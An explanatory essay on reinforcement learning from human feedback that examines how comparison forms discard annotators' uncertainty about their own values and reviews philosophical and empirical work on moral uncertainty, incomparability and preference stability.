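# Eliciting people's uncertainty about their own values

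## How AI systems are trained on people's preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems produce. Usually, a person looks at two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these picks and use them to teach the system what people tend to prefer. The method became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It is most useful where nobody can mark an answer right or wrong, such as when deciding how blunt an assistant should be with someone who wants comfort. In these cases, a person's pick depends partly on their values. However, the data usually hold only a *point preference* for each question, which is a single answer such as "A is better than B" with no record of how sure the person was.

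RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as arithmetic or code. Developers also use AI models to make some of the comparisons, in a proportion that outsiders do not know, but they still pay people to make comparisons too. In the document it published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it engages workers to do. The training recipe in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) includes newly collected preference data.

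### The steps

The process starts with a language model, a program that has learned to continue text by predicting what comes next. The model has already had some training in following instructions. Developers collect two responses to the same request (a prompt), either from this model or from different ones. An annotator, a person paid or asked to judge responses, then compares the two.

Developers ask people to compare answers because most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real comparison as its running example. Someone asked whether the model knew who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source because political positions change.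 The annotator preferred the second answer, and the record consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

Next, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses to prompts. It is often a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced by a part that outputs a single number, the score. Developers adjust it until the responses annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The reward model can then score responses no annotator has seen. Developers need this because no workforce could judge everything a model writes during training.

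In the last step, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the goal as maximising the average score minus a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from where it started. The penalty is included because the reward model only estimates what people like, and a language model trained hard enough on the scores alone can learn to exploit the estimate's mistakes. Some developers leave out the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they still need the same records from annotators.

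### From comparisons to scores

To get from picks to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score rA and response B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where P is a probability and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. As A's lead grows, the probability climbs towards 1 without reaching it. Only the gap between the scores counts: adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a score of 7 has no meaning until there is another score to set beside it.

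Rearranged, the formula gives the gap for any probability P as the natural logarithm ln(P/(1 − P)). For a probability of 0.6, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41. For 0.95, it is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln(19) ≈ 2.94. So a response that wins 95% of the time leads by roughly seven times as much as one that wins 60% of the time.

Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If that probability was 0.6, the penalty is 0.51; if it was 0.95, the penalty is 0.05. Suppose ten annotators compare the same two responses and six choose A. The total penalty is smallest when A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. If nineteen out of twenty choose A, the best difference is 2.94.

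In ordinary training data, many pairs get only one judgement. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from the strength of preferences, had four judgements for every pair in one dataset and drew one at random to imitate typical RLHF data. When the only judgement favours A, raising A's score further above B's always reduces the penalty, however hesitant the annotator was. In practice, the gap between the scores stays limited because people chose differently between similar responses elsewhere in the data, and because training usually passes through the data only once.

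The probability in the formula describes a population's preferences, though it is easy to misread as a measure of how sure one person is. Developers usually assume, often without noticing, that each label (0 or 1) is one random draw from a whole population's preferences, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains. There is no true label, because different annotators may legitimately prefer different things. On this reading, 0.6 means that six people in ten would choose A, not that any of them is 60% sure. A population in which 60% are certain of A and 40% are certain of B would produce the same mix of labels as one in which everybody wavers and picks A six times in ten.

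Some newer reward models do not use the formula. A generative reward model writes a critique of the responses before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on another NVIDIA model, cites several studies in which generative reward models performed better than Bradley-Terry models on unfamiliar material. But NVIDIA trains them to come close to annotators' ratings and rankings, so they too can learn only what annotators could express in that form.

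### What a comparison form records

Companies rarely publish their forms. One of the best-documented public examples comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. Lambert counts the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data. Developers still train on it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, lists HelpSteer3 among its RLHF data.

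The annotator reads a conversation and two possible replies, and rates each reply from 1 to 5 on several qualities, most importantly overall helpfulness. The annotator then compares the replies on a six-option scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or rejects both as invalid. Under the guidelines, the helpfulness ratings should differ by at most one point for "slightly better", one or two points for "better", and two or more for "much better". Finally, the annotator writes a sentence or two of explanation.

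The form has no option for a tie, so an annotator who thinks the replies are equally good must mark the shorter one as "slightly better". Annotators who are certain of a small difference use the same label, and the guidelines also prescribe it when the difference is "a matter of personal preference". The written explanations do little to separate these cases, because annotators must avoid first-person statements such as "I think that...", which is how most people would signal doubt. The form also has nowhere for annotators to report how sure they are.

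Ratings on the strength scale seem to reflect more than strength of preference. Annotators at one contractor, Scale AI, mostly gave answers around "better", while those at another, Translated, which handled the languages other than English, stayed closer to the middle. Wang and colleagues call Translated's answers "hedged". They suspect that Scale AI had trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, but acknowledge that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the replies more alike.

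Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses, and Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed best. If those three lay more than two steps apart, the team discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that an annotator had missed something. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to a whole number. For example, two judgements of "slightly better" for Response 1 and one for Response 2 are scored as −1, −1 and +1, which average −0.33 and round to 0. The published dataset includes pairs that come out at 0, but the team did not use them to train its reward models. For the remaining pairs, it used a version of the Bradley-Terry penalty in which stronger preferences count for more. Other developers discard preference strength. Lambert describes early work in which developers collected answers on an eight-point scale but reduced each one to A or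 B before training.

Other forms let people decline to choose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, participants could answer "about the same", and 148 of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks were ties. When ten of the participants repeated their comparisons three days later, they favoured the same response 68% of the time. Annotators for *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) chose between two courses of action in everyday situations and could mark "neutral" if neither was distinctly preferable. They did so in 7% of about 23,000 answers, and the researchers counted each as half a vote for each side. A tie option identifies some people who are unsure, but groups them with people who are sure that the two options are equally good. It also misses anyone who leans slightly one way and chooses that side.

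The rating form in *WorldJen* (2026), a test of AI video generators, comes closest to asking people how sure they are. Annotators chose between two videos and added what the paper calls a confidence signal, marking their choice as "slightly", "clearly" or "much" better. But the same passage also describes these levels as capturing the strength of the preference, which can differ from how sure someone is. Someone may be certain that one reply is slightly better than another because the two differ only by a spelling mistake. An annotator may also feel that a choice matters enormously and have very little idea which option is right, for example when a woman has learned something painful about her family and one reply urges her to tell her dying father while the other urges her to keep it from him.

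### Putting a number on being unsure

Researchers who study beliefs about facts have an established way to record how sure someone is. They use a subjective probability, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a particular person expects something, given what she knows. Suppose Ana is waiting for a plumber who has promised to come in the afternoon, and she puts the chance that he arrives before two o'clock at 0.2. Her husband, who has just spoken to the plumber on the phone, might put it at 0.01, and both estimates could be reasonable. A bet gives the number a definite meaning. If Ana's probability is 0.2, she should find two offers equally appealing: a prize if the plumber comes before two, or the same prize if she draws a red ball from a bag where 20 of the 100 balls are red.

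Ana can do the same for the rest of the day. She might give 0.2 to his arriving before two, 0.3 to between two and three, 0.3 to between three and half past four, 0.15 to between half past four and half past six, and 0.05 to later than that or not at all. These numbers add up to 1 and together form a probability distribution, which shows how likely she thinks each possibility is. People often summarize a distribution with a median or a 90% interval. The median is the point with half the probability on either side, which for Ana is three o'clock. A 90% interval is a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the answer, usually with 5% left over at each end. If 0.05 of the 0.2 she gave to his arriving before two is for before a quarter past one, her interval runs from a quarter past one to half past six.

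Her husband's median may also be three o'clock, with an interval between 2:45 and 3:15. They would both say "three o'clock" if asked for a single guess.

A person's uncertainty about which of two responses is better can be expressed as one number, the probability she would give to A being better by her own standards. Suppose two annotators read the replies about the dying father and both tick A. One would give A a probability of 0.95, while the other, who nearly ticked B, would give it 0.55. The training data contain the same entry for both. Should developers record this difference, and if so, how could they ask annotators about it?

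## What it means to be unsure of one's own values

Ruth, the annotator who gave reply A a probability of 0.55, could have been unsure in several different ways. Reply A favours telling the dying father, and reply B opposes it. Ruth read both carefully and could not settle on one. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about her state of mind, and the meaning of her 0.55 depends on who is right.

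*Value uncertainty* is a person's uncertainty about what they value or how much they value it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give an example in *Moral Uncertainty*. Alice has £20, which she could spend on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but she does not know whether she has to donate it, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

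### Doubts that look alike

Few doubts are as purely about values as Alice's. Ruth may hesitate because she does not know how long the father has to live, or whether he already suspects. Those are questions of fact, and if a doctor's answer would make up her mind, her doubt was not about her values. A rough way to separate factual doubt from doubt about values is to imagine that Ruth gets a true answer to every factual question she can think of. Any doubt she still has is about values. Most annotators probably have some of each, and a form with only the question "how sure are you?" does not separate them.

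A person can be indifferent between two options without being unsure about them. If two replies are identical except that one has "big" where the other has "large", Ruth can be certain that neither is better. An inattentive annotator need not be unsure either. Someone who clicks A on the last forty comparisons before lunch without reading them may well click differently the next day. Their answers would look uncertain, even though they might have firm views on all forty questions.

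Two people can also disagree without either being in doubt. Ruth's brother may be certain that the father should know, and her sister may be just as certain that he should not.

Sometimes an AI system is unsure of a person's values. An "assistance game" is a mathematical model of a machine helping a person without knowing what the person wants. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) describes these games as cooperative decision problems in which the system must reason with incomplete information about preferences. For example, a travel assistant might assign a probability of 0.5 to its user wanting a window seat, even though she has always insisted on one. In the usual version of the game, the person knows her own goals and only the machine has to learn them, so Ruth's problem does not come up.

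### Beliefs about what is right

MacAskill and colleagues treat a state like Ruth's as belief divided among moral views. She has a *credence*, or subjective probability, in each view. Suppose her credence is 0.55 that people have a right to the truth about their own family, and 0.45 that sparing a dying man pain matters more. The first view favours A and the second favours B, so her credence that A is the better reply is 0.55.

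This does not commit her to picking A. Under each view, the options also have ratings for how strong the reasons for choosing them are, which MacAskill and colleagues call choiceworthiness. Where these ratings can be given as numbers, their default advice is to multiply each rating by the credence in that view and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose telling the father is better by 1 unit on the first view, while silence is better by 5 units on the second. Telling then scores 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 and silence scores 0.45 × 5 = 2.25. Ruth should pick B by this rule, although she thinks A is more likely to be right. It is difficult to say what makes a unit on one view equal to a unit on the other, and the book has a chapter on this problem.

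The account fits the case of the dying father better than it fits many of the questions annotators face. MacAskill and colleagues write about what people morally ought to do, but an annotator who cannot decide whether an assistant should be blunt or gentle may not think there is a correct answer.

It also assumes that a moral judgement is a belief, which can be true or false. Philosophers known as non-cognitivists think a moral judgement is closer to a desire, and it is odd to ask how likely a desire is to be true. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, offers them a way to make sense of doubt. On MacAskill and colleagues' reading, he proposes that someone who wonders whether an action is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of herself would disapprove of it. Ruth can put a probability on that without believing in moral facts. The idea also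 appeals outside this debate, since many people who say they are unsure what they value seem to mean that they don't know what they would conclude if they had time to think it through.

It is hard to decide which version of a person counts as improved. Ruth might choose A if she had all the facts, and B if she had all the facts and had also spent a month nursing dying patients. If she does not know which version of herself to trust, she cannot express that doubt about her values as a guess about what her improved self would choose, because she does not know which version is the improved one.

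Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, argues that moral doubt is a conflict between a motivating reason for A and a motivating reason for B, when a person cannot have both. This account does not require any belief about right and wrong, or about an improved self. He borrows the idea of such a conflict from psychology. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists measured attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the two sides separately, and it turned out that people could feel strongly both for and against the same thing. Plato's Leontius, who wanted to look at some corpses and was disgusted by the wish, is an example. A single scale would place him in the middle, among people who do not care either way. On Makins's account, Ruth may not be missing any information about herself, because she wants the father to know the truth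 and also wants him to die in peace.

### Preferences without sharp edges

Or Ruth may have a preference, but only a rough one. *The Physics of Preference* (Maksymov and Pogrebna, 2023) describes experiments in which people chose between a lottery and various sure payments, making each choice four times. One lottery offered an 80% chance of £40, and the sure payments ran from £16 to £36. A typical participant always took the lottery when the payment was low and always took the cash when it was high. In between was an "imprecision interval", where the participant sometimes took the lottery and sometimes the cash. For this lottery, 59 of the 81 participants showed such an interval, and over five lotteries the proportion ranged from 73% to 98%. Some of these inconsistent choices may have been slips. But if the intervals are real, people do not have an exact cash value for a simple lottery, and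 it would be surprising if they had one for honesty.

Many philosophers go further and hold that some options are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual explanation is that the options do well in different respects and nothing determines exactly how to weigh those respects against each other. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, model this by considering all the preference orderings that a person could reasonably have. These orderings can differ, typically because there are several reasonable ways to weigh the different respects. A is better than B if all the orderings rank A above B. If the orderings disagree, A and B are incommensurable, which is their term for what other philosophers often call incomparable.

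Hájek and Rabinowicz add that this comes in degrees. People may have no idea how to compare the genius of Einstein and Bach. Comparing Einstein with Chopin is a little easier, with Schumann easier still, and with Salieri not difficult at all. As the composers become less impressive, a larger share of the reasonable orderings puts Einstein first.

### The small-improvement test

Philosophers test whether someone who cannot choose between two options is indifferent by slightly improving one of them. Suppose Sam is choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as an artist, and thinks that neither is better. If he is indifferent, the two careers are worth the same to him, so adding two days of holiday to the law career should make him prefer it. If he still thinks that neither is better, though he agrees that law with the extra holiday is better than law without it, then he does not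 seem to have been indifferent.

Write x for law, x+ for law with the extra holiday, and y for art. Sam accepts three statements:

1. Neither x nor y is better than the other.
2. Neither x+ nor y is better than the other.
3. x+ is better than x.

If x and y were equally good, the third statement would make x+ better than y, which contradicts the second. So x is neither better nor worse than y, and the two are not equally good.

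A developer could do the same with Ruth by tidying a clumsy sentence in reply A and asking her again. If she had first answered "about the same", her second answer would help show whether she saw a tie or could not decide.

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tried the test on people recruited online. Of the 99 asked about law and art, 42 answered that neither career was better. After the extra holiday was added, 33 of the 42 still gave that answer and nine chose law. In a separate group that compared two equally appealing law firms, 92 people said at first that neither was better, but only nine still said so once one firm offered the holiday. Messerli and Reuter found a similar contrast in another pair of comparisons. Most people who were undecided between going out with friends and doing sports stayed undecided, but most who were undecided between two fitness clubs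 did not.

Only 20 of the 33 people who stayed undecided about law and art agreed with the third statement, that law with the extra holiday was better than law without it. If the other 13 really saw no improvement, they may simply have been indifferent between the two careers. Messerli and Reuter suggest that some of them may have repeated their previous answer without much thought, or noticed that a different one would be inconsistent. Still, of the 42 people who began by preferring neither career, 33 stayed undecided but only 20 showed the complete pattern.

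Philosophers also disagree about what the complete pattern shows. Joseph Raz took it as a sign of incomparability. Derek Parfit thought that such options could be roughly equal, and Ruth Chang argues that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Messerli and Reuter tried to decide between strict incomparability and rough equality or parity by asking 71 people who were torn between law and architecture how many extra days of holiday would settle the choice. The average answer was about nine. They reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would be choosing only on the basis of the holidays, so those who cared more about holidays should have needed fewer extra days, but they found no such relationship. This is weak evidence for rough comparability, because it rests on the absence of a correlation in a small group and a single pair of careers.

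*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* raises a more basic problem. The test assumes transitivity, here the principle that whatever is better than one of two equal things is better than the other. The three answers do not show whether to give up that principle or the assumption that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Someone who keeps the second assumption could take the same answers as proof that transitivity fails.

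Another reply keeps both assumptions and explains Sam's answers by his imperfect knowledge of his own values. Suppose that by his own standards law is worth 70 and art 74, but his sense of either number can be off by 10. The holiday raises law to 71, and he cannot tell 70 or 71 from 74. He can tell that law is better with the holiday than without it, because the holiday is the only difference. So he accepts all three statements, even though art is better for him. The careers could even be exactly equal. If both were worth 70, he could fail to notice that the holiday made law better than art. On this reading, the test shows only that Sam does not know that the options are equal.

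Messerli and Reuter find the reply implausible. They argue that if the two careers were merely too close to call, most people should have detected a preference after the improvement. This is a fair objection if Sam's uncertainty about how much he values each career is smaller than the value of two days off. For a choice between whole careers, that uncertainty could easily be much larger. The test separates people like Sam and Ruth from people who are confident of a tie, but it cannot establish whether Sam and Ruth have a hidden preference.

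### Preferences made while answering

Perhaps Ruth had no preference until the two replies appeared on her screen. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of two decades of experiments, Slovic argues that people often have no "master list" of preferences to read from when a choice is important, complex or unfamiliar. They construct a preference on the spot, and that preference depends on how someone asks the question.

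The main evidence is that people give opposite answers to questions that ought to be equivalent. In one experiment, participants compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing, and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. The researchers then inferred which programme each person would have picked at the original figures. For example, someone who wrote that the more expensive programme would need to cost less than its original $55 million to be as good as the other should choose the cheaper one. Only 4% of these inferred choices favoured the programme that saved more lives.

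Slovic argues that people look for a reason when they choose, and saving more lives is a good one, whereas filling in a figure makes them trade lives against money. Gamblers at a Las Vegas casino showed a related pattern when they compared two bets, each worth nine chips on average. One had a high chance of a modest win and the other a low chance of a large win. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the riskier one. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose between bets and on the size of the prize when they price them.

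The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results, but found that the reversals persisted under every control they tried. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That can support either side, because the penalties may have helped people discover what they already wanted or taught them to build consistent preferences. An annotator who judges a family dilemma once has no such training.

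Not everyone accepts that preferences are constructed to this extent. *The Synthesis of Preference* discusses Itamar Simonson's argument that many demonstrations of constructed preferences result from the methods used, together with people's difficulty in judging the value of anything in isolation. If so, people could have preferences of their own that these experiments measure poorly. The disagreement is also partly about the word "constructed". If it means only that a preference changes with context, then all preferences are constructed, according to the review article *Values and preferences*.

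A middle position seems the most plausible for annotators. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) point out that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. For example, Ruth may have cared about honesty and mercy since childhood but never considered which should take priority at a stranger's deathbed.

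### How sure and how much

Whatever kind of state Ruth is in, her confidence is separate from the strength of her preference. Smith (2009), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, makes the same distinction for judgements about how much something matters. Makins, for instance, is as sure that it is wrong to lie as he is that it is wrong to torture someone innocent, yet he thinks torture is much worse. Lenman lists a third quality, robustness, which is how stable that confidence is when new information comes in. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate high confidence with low robustness by describing someone who switches between strong opinions depending on which newspaper she has read.

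Suppose a form has a slider on which 0 means B is far better, 0.5 is a tie, 0.6 means A is slightly better and 1 means A is far better. Tom is sure that A is slightly better, so he chooses 0.6. Leila thinks there is a 60% chance that A is far better and a 40% chance that B is. If she averages the two positions, weighted by those chances, she also gets 0.6 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0). A reward model trained with 0.6 as its target learns the same gap between the scores of A and B in both cases.

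Developers could ask instead for the probability that A is better. Tom would answer 100% and Leila 60%. But then developers couldn't tell Leila from Omar, who thinks there is a 60% chance that A is slightly better and a 40% chance that B is slightly better.

| | B far better | B slightly better | A slightly better | A far better | Average slider position | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
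| Tom | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Leila | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Omar | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.6 |

An assistant that gives the wrong reply makes a small mistake in Omar's case and a serious one in Leila's. No single number in the table distinguishes all three people for the right reasons. The slider position gives Omar a different number from the other two, but it puts him close to Leila, whose situation is very different.

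### What the probability would be about

Ana gave a probability of 0.2 to the plumber coming before two o'clock, which would either happen or not. It is less obvious what Ruth's 0.55 is a probability of.

If she is unsure which moral view is correct, 0.55 is her probability that A is the right reply. This assumes that a correct view exists, and nobody can look it up. If she is unsure what she would choose on reflection, 0.55 is her probability that she would choose A. That is easier to test than a moral fact, because she can spend a week on the question with more information, provided someone has said what kind of reflection counts. If she has an exact preference that she cannot see clearly, 0.55 is her probability that it favours A, though she has no obvious way to check except by asking herself again.

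If her preference is imprecise, 0.55 could be her forecast of how often she would pick A when facing the same choice many times, which other people could test. But picking A 55% of the time doesn't mean she assigns a 55% probability to A being better, because she may not think either option is better.

If Ruth is ambivalent in the way Makins describes, there is no hidden answer for her to be right or wrong about. She might say 0.55 to convey that she is drawn slightly more to honesty than to mercy. That number would measure how strongly she is drawn, and there is no reason it should follow the rules of probability.

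Incomparability also causes a problem when a form requires the probabilities of A being better and B being better to add up to 1. If Ruth is certain that replies A and B are incomparable, she should give zero to both, so she cannot fill in the form without reporting something she does not believe. In Hájek and Rabinowicz's model, if 11 out of 20 reasonable ways of ordering the replies put A first, A's share is 0.55. But Ruth could know that share for certain, so it does not express any doubt. If she only suspects that the replies are incomparable, she can use ordinary probabilities, such as 0.3 for A being better, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for neither, as long as the form lets her enter the 0.5.

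On Slovic's account, Ruth may have no preference for the number to describe until she answers. She can still predict her answer, but only if she knows how she will be asked. In the road safety experiment, the right forecast for a random participant was 0.67 with one version of the question and 0.04 with the other. Developers who want a probability from Ruth in this situation have to choose which event it refers to, such as her answer to the same question, in the same words, next month.

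## The argument for recording uncertainty, premise by premise

Asking Ruth for a probability takes time and money, and developers have trained useful assistants without it. The argument for asking anyway has four premises:

1. People are often unsure about the questions that matter for alignment, meaning the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values.
2. Point preferences lose this uncertainty.
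3. Asking people how sure they are recovers some of it.
4. A system trained with this information would behave better than one trained without it.

The argument needs all four premises. If people rarely hesitate, there is little to record, and if developers can infer hesitation from ordinary choices, they have no reason to ask about it. Studies in which the same people answered the same question more than once bear on both points.

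### People who change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people recruited online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They ran two studies, with 30 and 82 recruits. In the second, the descriptions gave each patient's weight, number of elderly dependents and time on the waiting list, as well as the years of life they would gain and the hours they could work after the transplant. Participants made 60 decisions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

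The researchers repeated six decisions in every session, twice in the second study. They swapped the patients' positions and reordered the features so that people were less likely to notice the repeats. Many recruits dropped out, so the results cover the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers.

Three of the repeated decisions were easy, and over 99% of answers favoured the same patient. The others were meant to be hard. In one of them, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. Patient A received 53% of the answers.

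Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that favored the patient they chose more often. Someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%. In the second study, people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on the easy decisions and 12 to 14% of the time on the hard ones. In the first study, only one of the supposedly hard decisions really divided people, and they departed from their usual choice on it 10% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%, but none of the averages in its tables is as high as 18%.

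People varied a lot in how consistently they chose. On each hard decision in the second study, between 15 and 23 people made the same choice every time, while eight or nine scored below 70% for consistency. Flipping a coin would score about 60%. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six decisions.

Carelessness does not explain these changes well, because people who clicked without reading would also have changed their answers on the easy decisions. The researchers also excluded every session in which someone gave the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten. On all three hard decisions, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, with a median of eight seconds compared with six.

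The changes seem to have more to do with how closely matched the two patients were. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used the weights to score the two patients. The closer the scores, the less stable the person's answers were (on the hard decisions, the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43). Boerstler and colleagues treat a small gap as a sign that the decision was difficult, although they did not ask participants how difficult it felt. The measure is also slightly circular, because the repeated decisions, which made up 12 of the 60 in each session, helped to determine the weights. If a person kept switching on one of them, that would have brought those two patients' scores closer together.

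Switching is an imperfect sign of uncertainty. People who are merely indifferent may switch too, as Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who leans very slightly towards A may pick A twenty times out of twenty.

People can also switch because their priorities change. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "response noise", where a person has fixed priorities but wavers when two options are close, from "preference noise", where the priorities themselves vary. A person with preference noise might care most about waiting time on Monday and about years of life on Friday. In the paper's simulations, a method that chose each question based on previous answers learned a person's priorities faster than one that asked random questions, even with response noise. With preference noise, it had an advantage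 only when the noise was small.

The kidney data offer some evidence that people's priorities shift. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate predictive model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed 80% of the time, while models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. This small gap is not quite a fair measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions and so had far more data behind them. When simulated participants followed a fixed rule perfectly, their session models agreed 89% of the time. The nine-point difference between simulated and real participants is probably a better indication of how much the real participants' priorities moved.

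Choosing who gets a kidney is a moral question, but most annotators don't make such decisions. Their work is closer to the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where ten people favoured the same AI response 68% of the time after three days. If everybody picks their favourite with probability p each time, two picks match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting p to 0.8 gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, as we would expect if people chose their favourite four times out of five. The true figure may be a little higher, because the form also had an "about the same" option and switching to it counted as a change.

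When people had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 comparisons, compared with 17 of 29 when they had called it "slightly better". This is what one would expect if weak preferences are less settled, but with so few comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Answers from people with no opinion

Some people may change their answers because they had no opinion in the first place. Such an answer is called a *non-attitude*. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers were barely related to those they had given to the same questions earlier. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF has the same problem, and that developers should check whether an answer reflects a preference before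 deciding how to combine it with others.

They searched PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies, for cases where one person had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and sorted them into four types. On their account, a non-attitude gives no information about a person's values, while a constructed preference, in Slovic's sense, gives some. A measurement artifact comes from confusion or careless reading. A genuine preference is the most informative, although it may not have settled yet.

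| Type | Cases | One annotator's ratings of the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person: 63 and 85 |

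These cases do not show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for inconsistency. The researchers also sorted the cases by judging for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the reply, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting was almost certain to be classed as a non-attitude. All 25 non-attitudes came from greetings, thanks and similar small talk (18 cases) or from factual questions (7). Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classed three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. They warn that these problems are common in judgements about values, but they give no example from PRISM of a non-attitude on such a question.

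Inattention is a serious rival explanation. A person who gives a greeting 10 points and later 100 may have been clicking through. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain every inconsistency, but this does not establish what happened in these 44 cases. The variation with content is weak evidence because the researchers classified each case partly by its type of content. The kidney study answers the objection better because its easy decisions would have exposed careless participants.

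Ghafouri and colleagues also used a dataset described in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests seemed to mean the same thing, and in 17% of cases a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other 0. But those two requests were not quite equivalent. The one that scored higher on average asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asked for a plan to maximise power output. Some of the difference in ratings may have been a reasonable response to what the requests said.

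The largest claim in the paper is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy, and compared how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme with how widely random sets of that person's ratings varied. An annotator could therefore count as inconsistent without ever changing an answer. Suppose a careful annotator gives 5 to a question about how schools store grades and 95 to a request for a pupil's home address. Both are about privacy, so her ratings vary widely within the theme, and she looks inconsistent because she noticed the difference between a harmless request and a dangerous one.

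To get the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and counted a majority of ratings above 50 as "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Out of 150 requests, 17 would be 11%. Adding the two counts gives a percentage close to the 18.6%, but the appendix does not explain that figure.

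Li and colleagues also deliberately filled the dataset with borderline requests. They created versions of each request at eleven levels of harm, and aimed to take 64% of the final set from the middle three. Many verdicts on such requests are near the dividing line, so they could change no matter which annotators were removed. A fair comparison would also test removing a random half of the annotators, but the paper does not report one. The result shows that verdicts on borderline requests depend on who gets counted, but not that nearly a fifth of them come from people without real opinions.

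The kidney study is therefore the best evidence that people are often unsure, and it supports a moderate version of the claim. People give stable answers to easy moral questions. On divisive ones, most people usually give the same answer when asked again, and a minority seem to have barely any preference between the options. Annotators judging AI responses may be somewhat less stable, but the evidence for this comes from ten people.

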